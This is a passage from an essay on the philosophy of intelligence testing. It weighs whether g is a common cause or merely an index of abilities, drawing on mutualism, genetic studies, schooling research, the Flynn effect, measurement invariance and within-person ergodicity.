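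Development could also provide a test. Gilles Gignac argued that if abilities come to correlate by strengthening each other, they should correlate weakly in small children and more strongly later. He reported that the general factor is already stable from the age of three. He also thought it very unlikely that many separate influences would produce a pattern that one factor can summarize. Van der Maas and Kee-Jan Kan answered that the main premise of his criticism was wrong. The argument about coincidence is weaker than it sounds, since Thomson's random draws produce a one-factor pattern without coordination.

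Experiments would be more decisive than any of this. Under mutualism, if a teacher raised Ruth's limit for vocabulary from 10 to 14, her reasoning would eventually rise too, from 12.5 to 13.3. In a common cause model, improving one test result has no effect on the others, and only a change in g raises them all, in proportion to their loadings.

Genetic data offer a partial substitute for such experiments, because a child's test results cannot change the child's DNA. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst (2025), in *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective*, used four large samples, three American and one British. Earlier studies of this question had mostly supported g as a common cause. These researchers worked from polygenic scores, which add up many small differences in a person's DNA, each weighted by how strongly it goes with some trait. They extracted a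 "genetic g" from the scores for cognitive ability and educational attainment and compared three models:

1. Genetic g affects g, and g affects the tests. This fits a common cause.
2. Genetic g affects each test separately, and the tests make up g. This fits an index.
3. Genetic g has effects by both routes.

The third model fitted best in all four samples. Between 31 and 81 percent of the genetic effect on the tests passed through g. The paper concludes that g is both an index (formative) and a common cause (reflective).

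One variable can't both cause a set of test results and be their sum, so the conclusion makes sense only as a claim that some genetic influences act on the tests together and others act on them separately. Even that claim is uncertain. The third model had an advantage because it includes the routes of both the others, although the comparison took the number of routes into account. A bigger difficulty is that genetic g is itself a factor and may only summarize a great many unrelated effects. Shalizi points out that a g made up of Thomson's independent abilities would also look heritable if those abilities were heritable.

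Other genetic research also suggests that a single route through g does not fully explain the genetic overlap between cognitive tests and educational attainment. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* estimates the genetic correlation between g and educational attainment at 0.44 when every shared influence has to pass through g, and at 0.29 when two reasoning tests can have their own genetic links to attainment.

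### If g is an index

A share price index summarizes the prices of many companies' shares, and no company does well because the index is high. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue that g has the same status if either mutualism or Thomson's model is right. In both models the tests correlate without any variable that corresponds to g, so a person's score on the general factor is only a weighted sum of test results. They argue that looking for the gene or brain area behind it then makes no more sense than looking for the gene for health, which likewise sums up the state of many organs. They conclude that if the tests measure no separate thing, Boring's slogan is correct and intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure.

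Whether g is a common cause or an index changes what makes a test good. If g is a common cause, its tests are interchangeable, and a psychologist can add another test of working memory to measure the same g more precisely, just as another thermometer gives a better estimate of the same temperature. If g is an index, a different choice of tests produces a different index, and no choice is the right one. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom say that the choice rests mainly on predictive value, so the best test is the one that best predicts success in education, society or work. They accept that test makers may add computational thinking if a society comes to value it, and that even the number of books someone owns might go into the total.

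*The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* examined how g relates to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In that study, an index fitted the data about as well as a common cause, but only the language tests contributed to the index, while mathematics added next to nothing. A study of engineering students would presumably give mathematics much more weight, yet its index would also be called g.

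Denny Borsboom had also argued, in 2003, that models with a hidden variable make sense only for people who believe the variable is real. That is consistent with treating g as a mere index, which he and his co-authors do because they are realists about what the mind contains and think a realistic account of g's parts leaves no room for g itself. They say working memory may well depend on identifiable processes in the brain even if g does not.

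Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom offer instrumentalists only limited support. Their conclusion about g follows from a theory of how abilities develop, not from the premise that usefulness is all that matters in science, and it would fail if researchers found a common cause. On their view, whether we may treat intelligence as whatever predicts best depends on what produces the correlations, a question that a thorough instrumentalist regards as unnecessary.

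It is also unclear which abilities are real causes and which are only summaries. Kovacs and Conway agree that g is an index and does not cause good test performance, but they keep a causal role for broad abilities such as verbal or spatial skill. However, they also describe working memory capacity as the product of several processes, which suggests that it is partly an index too. A realist about the component abilities has to find a level at which they stop being summaries, and psychologists have not agreed on one.

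Because they treat g as an index, Kovacs and Conway recommend that psychologists report a profile of abilities along with the total, especially for people with high scores, whose abilities tend to differ most from one another. They do not consider the total arbitrary, since general factors from sufficiently varied batteries correlate almost perfectly.

### A real pattern without a mechanism

The philosopher Devin Curry accepts most of the mutualist account but thinks that van der Maas and colleagues dismiss g too quickly. In the 2021 article, Curry describes g as a poor model of both what ordinary people mean by intelligence and how the mind works. Curry thinks ordinary people mean being better than others at solving the intellectual problems that the person judging considers worth solving. People in different cultures value different problems, and g leaves many of them out. As a model of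 the mind, g omits every detail of how memory, language and reasoning affect one another.

Curry argues that those same omissions make g a good model of the connection between everyday intelligence and the interacting mechanisms, hence the term "bridge model". g keeps the part of everyday intelligence that depends on those mechanisms, and the aspects of the mechanisms that matter to people when they call someone clever. Similarly, a rail map that leaves out the streets and most of the landscape is a poor map of a city and of its countryside, but it shows well how to get from one to the other.

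This would also explain why g predicts so much. Universities and employers reward people whose minds let them do things that others value, not efficient mental processes for their own sake. The combination of mental traits that makes this possible is roughly what g picks out. Curry therefore expects g to predict success better than any good direct measure of mental functioning could. This claim can be tested, which is the best feature of the proposal. Curry can reasonably set aside the finding that simple reaction times predict death about as well as IQ does, because institutions do not award long life. A fairer test would compare how well g and direct measures predict school grades and careers.

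Curry (2025), in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, goes further and calls IQ real, in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", which are regularities in what people do that exist whether or not anyone describes them. Members of Mensa, for example, share more than their membership, since they are all unusually good at a particular group of analytical tasks. But Curry does not believe that IQ is a working part of anyone's mind, and he acknowledges that strong advocates of g, such as Jensen and Haier, disagree.

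Cars provide a simple comparison. Shalizi analysed ten measurements of various models and found that the leading factor was related to size. Larger cars tend to cost more, have bigger engines and more seats, and get fewer miles per gallon. Cars differ in size even though size is not one of their parts.

Curry thinks that test makers also strengthened the pattern they found. Terman and Merrill reported that they dropped tests that correlated poorly with the total "even though they were satisfactory in other respects". In Shalizi's first made-up table, the general factor accounted for 56 percent of the variation in five imaginary tests. When he removed the test that had little in common with that factor, the figure rose to 68 percent, although nothing about the other four had changed. Stronger correlations in modern tests are therefore poor evidence that the tests have come closer to measuring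 general intelligence.

The pattern of positive correlations may also be narrower than its name suggests. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom include tests of social intelligence among those that correlate positively with the rest, but Curry cites a 2022 study in which g was unrelated to measures of social intelligence, prudence and self-regulation. Curry compares IQ tests with a free-throw contest, which tests a real skill but would be a strange way to decide whether a basketball player is a better athlete than a footballer.

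But by this standard, a great many patterns are real. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks, which are weakly correlated and all help people succeed. He guesses that it would predict success better than IQ alone. Few people would call the score a discovery about human nature, but it would be a real pattern in much the same way as g. Curry would probably not object, having argued in the 2025 article that a pattern can be real without being worth much attention. Showing that g is an important scientific concept requires a stricter standard.

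### One mass, many explanations

Physicists have never had to decide whether a body's mass is one property or a summary of many. Newton, Mach, Einstein and the physicists who predicted the Higgs boson had very different ideas of what mass is or where it comes from, but all of them held that a body has one mass, which a balance can measure. When physicists found that most of a proton's mass comes from the energy inside it, they still treated its mass of 938 million electronvolts as a single property rather than a convenient average.

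Mass resembles an index in that the mass of a loaded cart is the sum of the masses of its parts, but nobody has to choose how to weight those parts. A kilogram of brick counts as much as a kilogram of wheel, so a cart with a loaded mass of 200 kilograms speeds up equally under the same push whether it carries bricks or books. An IQ score has no such natural weights, and a law school and an architecture school would have good reason to weight vocabulary and spatial puzzles differently.

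An object's resistance to a push and the pull of gravity on it could have depended on two separate quantities, but Newton settled that question with pendulum experiments. Spearman's and Thomson's models, however, both predict a correlation of 0.56 between tests 1 and 2, so that correlation cannot show which model is right.

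## What prediction alone cannot tell us

An admissions officer can forecast an applicant's grades without knowing whether Spearman or Thomson was right, because both models give the same forecast. But teachers also use intelligence to explain why a pupil did well, governments fund programmes to raise it, researchers compare it across generations, and psychologists write reports about it for individual children. A correlation is compatible with several answers to the questions these uses raise, so an instrumentalist must either look for other evidence or decline to answer them.

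### Explaining a performance

The British psychologist Michael Howe argued in *Intelligence as an Explanation* (1988) that the word "intelligence" describes how well people perform but does not explain it. Ten years later, in *Can IQ change?*, he again contrasted the view that "intelligence" is simply an abstract noun for the state of being intelligent with the view that it is an inner quality that makes people intelligent. If it is only a noun, saying that a girl solved a problem because of her intelligence is like saying a factory makes many cars because of its high productivity. Petrides, in *Radix Intelligence*, cites Howe in arguing that psychologists have turned g from a description into a cause, and imagines cardiologists who blame an irregular heartbeat on low "heartbeat regulation ability".

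In *What Do IQ Scores Mean?*, a column for teachers in American Educator, Eric Turkheimer and the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham describe a ten-year-old who excels on an algebra test. Someone looks up her IQ score, sees that it is high, and concludes that she did well because she is very intelligent. Turkheimer and Willingham call this circular, because the evidence for her intelligence is that she answered many questions correctly on the IQ test.

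But the algebra test is separate evidence, like the GCSEs that English pupils sat years after their reasoning tests. The explanation could have turned out to be false, unlike the cardiologists', whose only evidence for the ability is the heartbeat itself. So the IQ score does carry some information about why she did well.

An IQ score can narrow the search for the cause of a failure, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose that Tom, with an IQ of 125, and Sara, with an IQ of 82, fail the same algebra exam. Tom's failure is out of line with his results on other mental tasks, so his teacher should look for something particular to algebra or to that day, such as missed lessons or an illness. Sara's failure fits a wider pattern, so her teacher should look for something that affects many tasks. It could be low general ability, but it could also be poor eyesight, weak reading, lack of sleep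 or years of bad teaching.

Turkheimer and Willingham suggest that scores predict later results because the circumstances that produced a high score usually persist, not because of an inner capacity. A child who has books, good teachers and growing confidence at eight will probably still have them at twelve. This can't be the full explanation, since children from the same home differ a good deal, but no correlation between early scores and later marks could rule it out.

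Turkheimer has also admitted that the question is hard. In *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?*, he imagines a "health quotient" that averages measures such as blood pressure, cholesterol and lung function. It would predict deaths and medical bills, yet nobody would take it for an inner quality that makes people healthy. But he takes a low IQ score in someone with a brain injury to indicate what the person can do, as well as what they did on the test. He also wonders what it adds to call Lena, who plays the oboe well, a talented oboist. It might mean that she would improve more than other people with the same amount of practice.

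Explanations usually need claims about what would happen under different conditions. Saying that Sara failed because of low general ability implies that she would have done better with higher ability, but not much better with new glasses. The correlation between IQ scores and marks comes only from the conditions that children actually had.

An instrumentalist can decline to explain and lose little in practice. "Because she is intelligent" then becomes shorthand for "as her other results would lead us to expect". Howe was too strict if he meant that a description has no explanatory value, because a description that covers many tasks rules out some explanations. But an instrumentalist who declines to explain also gives up part of the comparison with physics, since Newton's followers used mass to explain why a loaded cart is slow to start.

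### Changing an outcome

Pupils who score 15 points higher than others on an IQ test get grades about half a standard deviation better on average, but it does not follow that raising one pupil's score by 15 points would raise that pupil's grades by as much, or at all. Just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, giving a child the answers to the test would raise the score without improving the child's grades.

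People can change their scores. Howe cites studies in which adopted children averaged about 20 points more than their biological parents and siblings. Critics object that gains from preschool programmes fade, and Howe replied that unused skills usually do. Boys from poor city districts made large gains in a four-year programme that emphasised mathematics, then lost much of their lead. A researcher found that their later schools were not teaching them the mathematics they needed to keep it. Many early programmes were also short. A typical two-month course in Head Start, the American preschool scheme for poor families, took about 180 hours, while a keen young musician needs about 3,000 hours of lessons and practice to reach the top grade of the British music examinations.

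Howe's argument shows that a score can change, but it also weakens the case for treating it as a lasting property. If people need continued teaching to keep a gain, an IQ score is more like physical fitness than height. In that case, a score at eleven may predict results at sixteen partly because most children's schooling stays much the same in between.

The best evidence on deliberate change comes from schooling. Able pupils stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less education doesn't isolate the effect of schooling. Turkheimer and Willingham describe a way around this. If children can start kindergarten only if they turn five by 30 September, a child born on 29 September starts a year before one born on 2 October, although they are practically the same age. Researchers can test many such children the following June, and the difference between the two groups' average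 scores estimates the effect of a year at school.

In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of this kind with two other types. One type compared people who had similar scores earlier in life but then had different amounts of schooling. The other examined reforms that kept pupils in school longer. The analysis covered 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people. The gain per extra year of school was about 1 point in studies that allowed for earlier scores, 2 points in studies of reforms and 5 points in studies of entry dates. These gains probably don't simply add up, since twelve years at 5 points each would come to 60 points. The evidence that school raises scores is still strong, because all three methods found gains and they have different weaknesses.

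Researchers disagree about whether schooling raises g or only test scores. If g is a common cause of those scores, an increase of half a standard deviation in g should raise scores on tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 by about 6, 5, 4.5 and 4 points on an IQ scale. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary checked this with 1,091 of the Scots who had taken the 1947 test at eleven and took a new set of tests at about seventy. After allowing for the score at eleven, they found that a model in which education improved particular skills directly fitted better than one in which it improved g.

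This was one sample from one generation, and nobody assigned its members to longer or shorter schooling at random. A defender of g can also point out that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains in every broad type of ability they studied. But schools teach many things, so separate gains in many skills would produce the same pattern. Howe criticized people who dismiss such gains as not "real" intelligence but treat IQ scores as valid measures of intelligence when it suits them. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to someone who always distinguishes g from the score. Such a person then needs a way to detect a rise in g.

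VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) offer a more general method in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*. When a single factor fits the answers to a questionnaire well, the hidden variable may cause later outcomes, or each item may have its own separate effect on them. A good fit is equally compatible with both. Researchers often assume the first without noticing, and so assume that the individual answers have no effects of their own.

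The two possibilities have different consequences, and researchers can check them even though nobody can observe the hidden variable. Suppose that one hidden variable is the only link between a set of tests and the rest of the world. A teaching programme can then raise the test results only by raising the hidden variable, so the children who attended it must lead the other children by amounts that match the loadings:

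$$\frac{\text{lead on test 1}}{\lambda_1} = \frac{\text{lead on test 2}}{\lambda_2}.$$

With loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, a lead of 4 points on test 1 requires a lead of 2.5 points on test 2. If the lead on test 2 is actually zero, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, then the hidden variable is not the only link, however well a single factor fits the correlations. By the same rule, the earlier test-score gaps between people who died during a study and people who survived must also be proportional to the loadings, even if a third factor, such as poverty, caused both the low scores and the deaths.

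VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a life satisfaction scale that asks people how far they agree with five statements. They found strong evidence against a single hidden variable. VanderWeele explains in *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) that four of the statements were associated with the risk of death, but "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" had practically no association with it.

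VanderWeele's other example shows that an index can predict an outcome without showing how to change it. A study of 76,362 American nurses used an index of social integration that combined marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. Nurses in the top quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21 percent lower than those in the bottom quarter. When the four parts were examined separately, only frequent attendance at services had a clear link with heart disease. A doctor relying on the index might tell a patient to make more friends, although there was no evidence in the study that this would protect the heart. Similarly, an IQ total may predict success in a job even if raising it, say by training people to copy symbols faster, has no effect on their work.

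VanderWeele thinks a scale that fails the test can still be useful, because people who value all its parts equally can use the average as a goal. For example, a school that values every test in a set of mental tests equally could reasonably aim to raise its pupils' average score, whether or not the tests share a cause.

The instrumentalist can't simply decline this use, because a concept that helps people choose among applicants but not decide how to teach them is much less useful than its defenders suggest. A better answer is to broaden prediction to include the effects of interventions. Mass meets this broader standard, unlike the barometer. But then the correlations that usually support the second premise are no longer enough, and the evidence has to come from trials, reforms and natural experiments based on birth dates.

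### Comparing generations

American children's scores on the Wechsler test for children rose by almost 18 points between 1947 and 2002. This rise, which also occurred in many other countries, is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. Ordinary test reports don't show it because publishers periodically test a new sample and reset the average to 100. Flynn compared the old standards with the new ones. A child who was average in 2002 would have scored about 118 by the standards of 1947.

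Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a lecture, works the figures backwards too. By the standards of 2002, the average child of 1947 had an IQ of about 82, and nearly a fifth of that generation would have scored 70 or below, low enough to count as intellectually disabled. Flynn belonged to that generation and called the conclusion absurd. The gains were also very uneven, as his figures for some of the subtests show:

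| Subtest | What the child does | Gain, 1947–2002, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Says how two things are alike | 24 |
| Coding | Copies symbols against the clock | 18 |
| Block Design | Copies a pattern with blocks | 16 |
| Comprehension | Answers questions about everyday situations | 11 |
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 4 |
| Arithmetic | Solves problems with numbers | 2 |
| Information | Answers general knowledge questions | 2 |

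Similarities and Information both load highly on g, so a rise in g alone should have raised scores on both by roughly the same amount. Instead, Similarities rose by 24 points and Information by 2. This clearly violates VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's rule, which applies to any outside variable, including year of birth. Flynn's explanation is that children learned to classify things as scientists do. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1947 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a child in 2002 was more likely to say that both are mammals.

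To compare two generations' ability, a psychologist needs measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both. People of equal ability should get the same result on average, whichever generation they belong to. A bathroom scale shows how this can fail. If its spring weakens over thirty years until it reads five kilograms too high, it will still rank family members correctly on any given morning and predict who needs larger clothes. But a daughter who weighs herself on it today can't compare her reading with her mother's from thirty years ago.

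For a mental test, the average result of people with ability $g$ is

$$\tau + \lambda g,$$

where $\lambda$ is the loading and $\tau$ is the result to expect from someone at the zero point of the ability scale. Invariance requires both numbers to stay the same over time. The $\tau$ for Similarities would change if schools taught children to classify animals without otherwise improving their reasoning, just as the zero point of the bathroom scale changed.

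In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for invariance in five pairs of samples from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each pair tested years apart on the same battery. They allowed for several common factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, instead of relying on g alone. Full invariance failed in all five comparisons, and they concluded that a rise in the common factors alone could not explain the gains in scores. Some of the improvement must be specific to certain tests, so people tested in 1967 and 1998 may get the same score without having the same ability. The gains can still be real improvements at particular kinds of task.

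In 2007, Flynn and Linda Gottfredson argued about what the gains meant. In Cato Unbound's *Shattering Intelligence*, Flynn accepts that g describes differences among people at any one time, but objects to using it to judge change. He complains that dismissing the gains as hollow, as Jensen did, protects g from any evidence against it. In his lecture, he compares intelligence with the decathlon. Good athletes tend to do well in all ten events, so a factor analysis would find an athletic g. If young people then became obsessed with the 100 metres, performance over thirty years might rise by one standard deviation in the sprint, by half of one in the hurdles and not at all in the high jump. A new factor analysis would still find much the same athletic g.

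In her Cato Unbound reply, *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect*, Gottfredson objects to the word "shattering". She points out that if everyone gained ten pounds, height and weight would correlate exactly as before. Likewise, the rise in Similarities scores doesn't affect whether the subtests correlate, and they still do. She adds that there is no evidence that g itself has risen, because if it had, the tests with the highest g loadings should have gained the most. She suspects that one of the narrower abilities increased instead. Like Jensen, she hopes reaction times, which have a true zero and equal units, will one day let psychologists compare generations directly.

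Gottfredson is right about the correlations, but Flynn had already conceded the point when he said that the same athletic g would emerge after thirty years. They also agree that the gains do not follow the g loadings. They disagree about whether gains matter if they aren't gains in g, and Flynn has the better case. A generation that has learned to reason about abstract categories can do something that most of its grandparents could not, whatever psychologists call the improvement.

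A correlation between two skills does not show that teaching one will improve the other, as Flynn's best example illustrates. Children who do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, also tend to be good at arithmetic. According to Flynn, American schools have taught matrix puzzles since about 1990 in the hope of improving children's mathematics. Yet between 1947 and 2002 scores on Raven's test rose by about 27 points while arithmetic hardly changed, so he thinks the schools are wasting their time. His evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because practice with patterns might have helped while something else, such as worse mathematics teaching, cancelled the benefit. A trial would be a better test.

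This problem is most serious for Boring's slogan that intelligence is what the tests test. If the slogan is right, and children now answer far more questions correctly on the same test, then average intelligence has risen by 18 points and Flynn's absurd conclusion about 1947 follows. A more careful instrumentalist can avoid this by comparing people only with others of their own time, as test publishers do when they set new norms.

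Even so, someone who cares only about forecasts can't ignore the problem. If average scores rise by a third of a point a year, a person who scores 75 on a test with twenty-year-old standards would score about 68 on one with new standards. Where eligibility for help requires a score of 70 or below, the age of the standards would determine whether that person qualifies. A formula that linked scores to careers in 1947 would also identify an average child of 2002 as a likely future professor. Psychologists can correct the formula once they have new data, but until then they need some reason to believe that the scores still mean what they did.

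### What a score says about one person

People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. Suppose that Ana types 40 words a minute with six mistakes a page, Ben types 60 with four, and Carla types 80 with two. Across the three typists, each extra ten words a minute goes with one fewer mistake. If Ben hurries and reaches 70 words a minute, though, he may make five mistakes rather than the three this pattern predicts. Speed and mistakes are negatively correlated across typists but positively correlated within Ben's own typing. Someone who read the data across typists correctly could therefore still be wrong to advise Ben to type faster to make fewer mistakes.

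Because g comes entirely from correlations between test scores across people, it does not show whether one child's vocabulary and puzzle skill rise and fall together, and the answer could differ from child to child.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that the standard models support causal claims only about differences between people. On their view, differences in g may cause differences in test scores even if nothing in any one person's head corresponds to g. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputed this in 2015, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In that theory, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Weinberger argued that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause for at least one part of that population, and ultimately for some individual. On his account, anyone who holds that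 g causes test scores must accept that changing some person's g would change that person's scores.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, found a gap in the argument. If John scores 1 on the g factor, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this means only that about 84 percent of people score below him. His score could drop to 0 because he changed, or because he stayed the same and everyone else rose by one standard deviation, and the model does not distinguish the two. If everyone else died, his position on the g factor would have no meaning. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would have missed it if he had ridden more slowly or if a rival had ridden faster.

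The gap is real, but it does not give g a useful causal role. If everyone else improved, John would still answer 40 questions correctly, and only his rank would fall. Researchers who look for genes or brain areas that affect intelligence are not interested in that kind of effect. Borsboom himself finds the purely comparative reading neither plausible nor desirable, and thinks it can't support the way psychologists usually talk about g. He defends only the narrower point that one can accept the statistics without believing in a g inside each person. Weinberger can accept this and still say that psychologists who use g to explain a person's answers need that belief, along with evidence for it that the model can't supply.

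Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, looked for such evidence in children by testing for ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the pattern across many people at one time matches the pattern within one person over time. Typing speed and accuracy are not ergodic, because faster typists tend to make fewer errors, but a given typist tends to make more errors when typing faster. Developmental psychologists often assume that mental growth is ergodic when they test children of different ages on one occasion and infer how a single child develops.

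Four studies of Greek children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 gave little support for the assumption in general. In one, 425 participants took varied tests twice, about a year apart. Their rank order hardly changed in deductive reasoning (the two sets of results correlated at 0.86) but changed a great deal in control of attention (0.30). In another, children took tests in three successive years. The correlations among the tests stayed nearly the same, but the children who improved generally in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In a third, children aged 5 to 7 had thirty sessions of attention training, and their abilities were much less closely linked within each child over time than between children. Demetriou and colleagues conclude that g, as psychologists usually measure it, was very stable but only weakly related to the processes that make a child's abilities grow.

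Measurement error could account for some of this. Suppose that a test correlates with itself at 0.90 when children repeat it at once and at 0.85 when they repeat it a year later. The reliability of the gains over the year is then

$$\frac{0.90-0.85}{1-0.85} \approx 0.33.$$

Even if gains in two abilities went together perfectly, the observed gains would correlate at only about 0.33. Demetriou and colleagues report that the reliability of change varied a good deal in the study of 425 participants. That study and one other also had only two real rounds of testing, which the researchers extended to ten with a statistical model, so the three-year study and the training study are better evidence. The results show that stable correlations between children are not enough to assume that g has a counterpart in a single child, but they don't prove that it has none.

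An instrumentalist can decline to make claims about what goes on inside a person. "Sara has an IQ of 82" then means that pupils who score 82 get, on average, marks somewhat below the middle. This is legitimate and often useful, but it describes a group Sara belongs to. Her parents will want to know whether help with memory would improve her reading, or whether she would catch up at a different school, and they cannot learn either from the group average.

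Declining also means giving up the comparison with mass. A kilogram is defined by a standard, but John's mass does not depend on anyone else's. Mass also affects acceleration in the same way whether we compare different objects or change the mass of one. Under the same pull, a 50-kilogram cart loaded with 150 kilograms of bricks accelerates as much as a different cart of 200 kilograms, so a physicist who had only compared different carts could predict how loading would affect this one.
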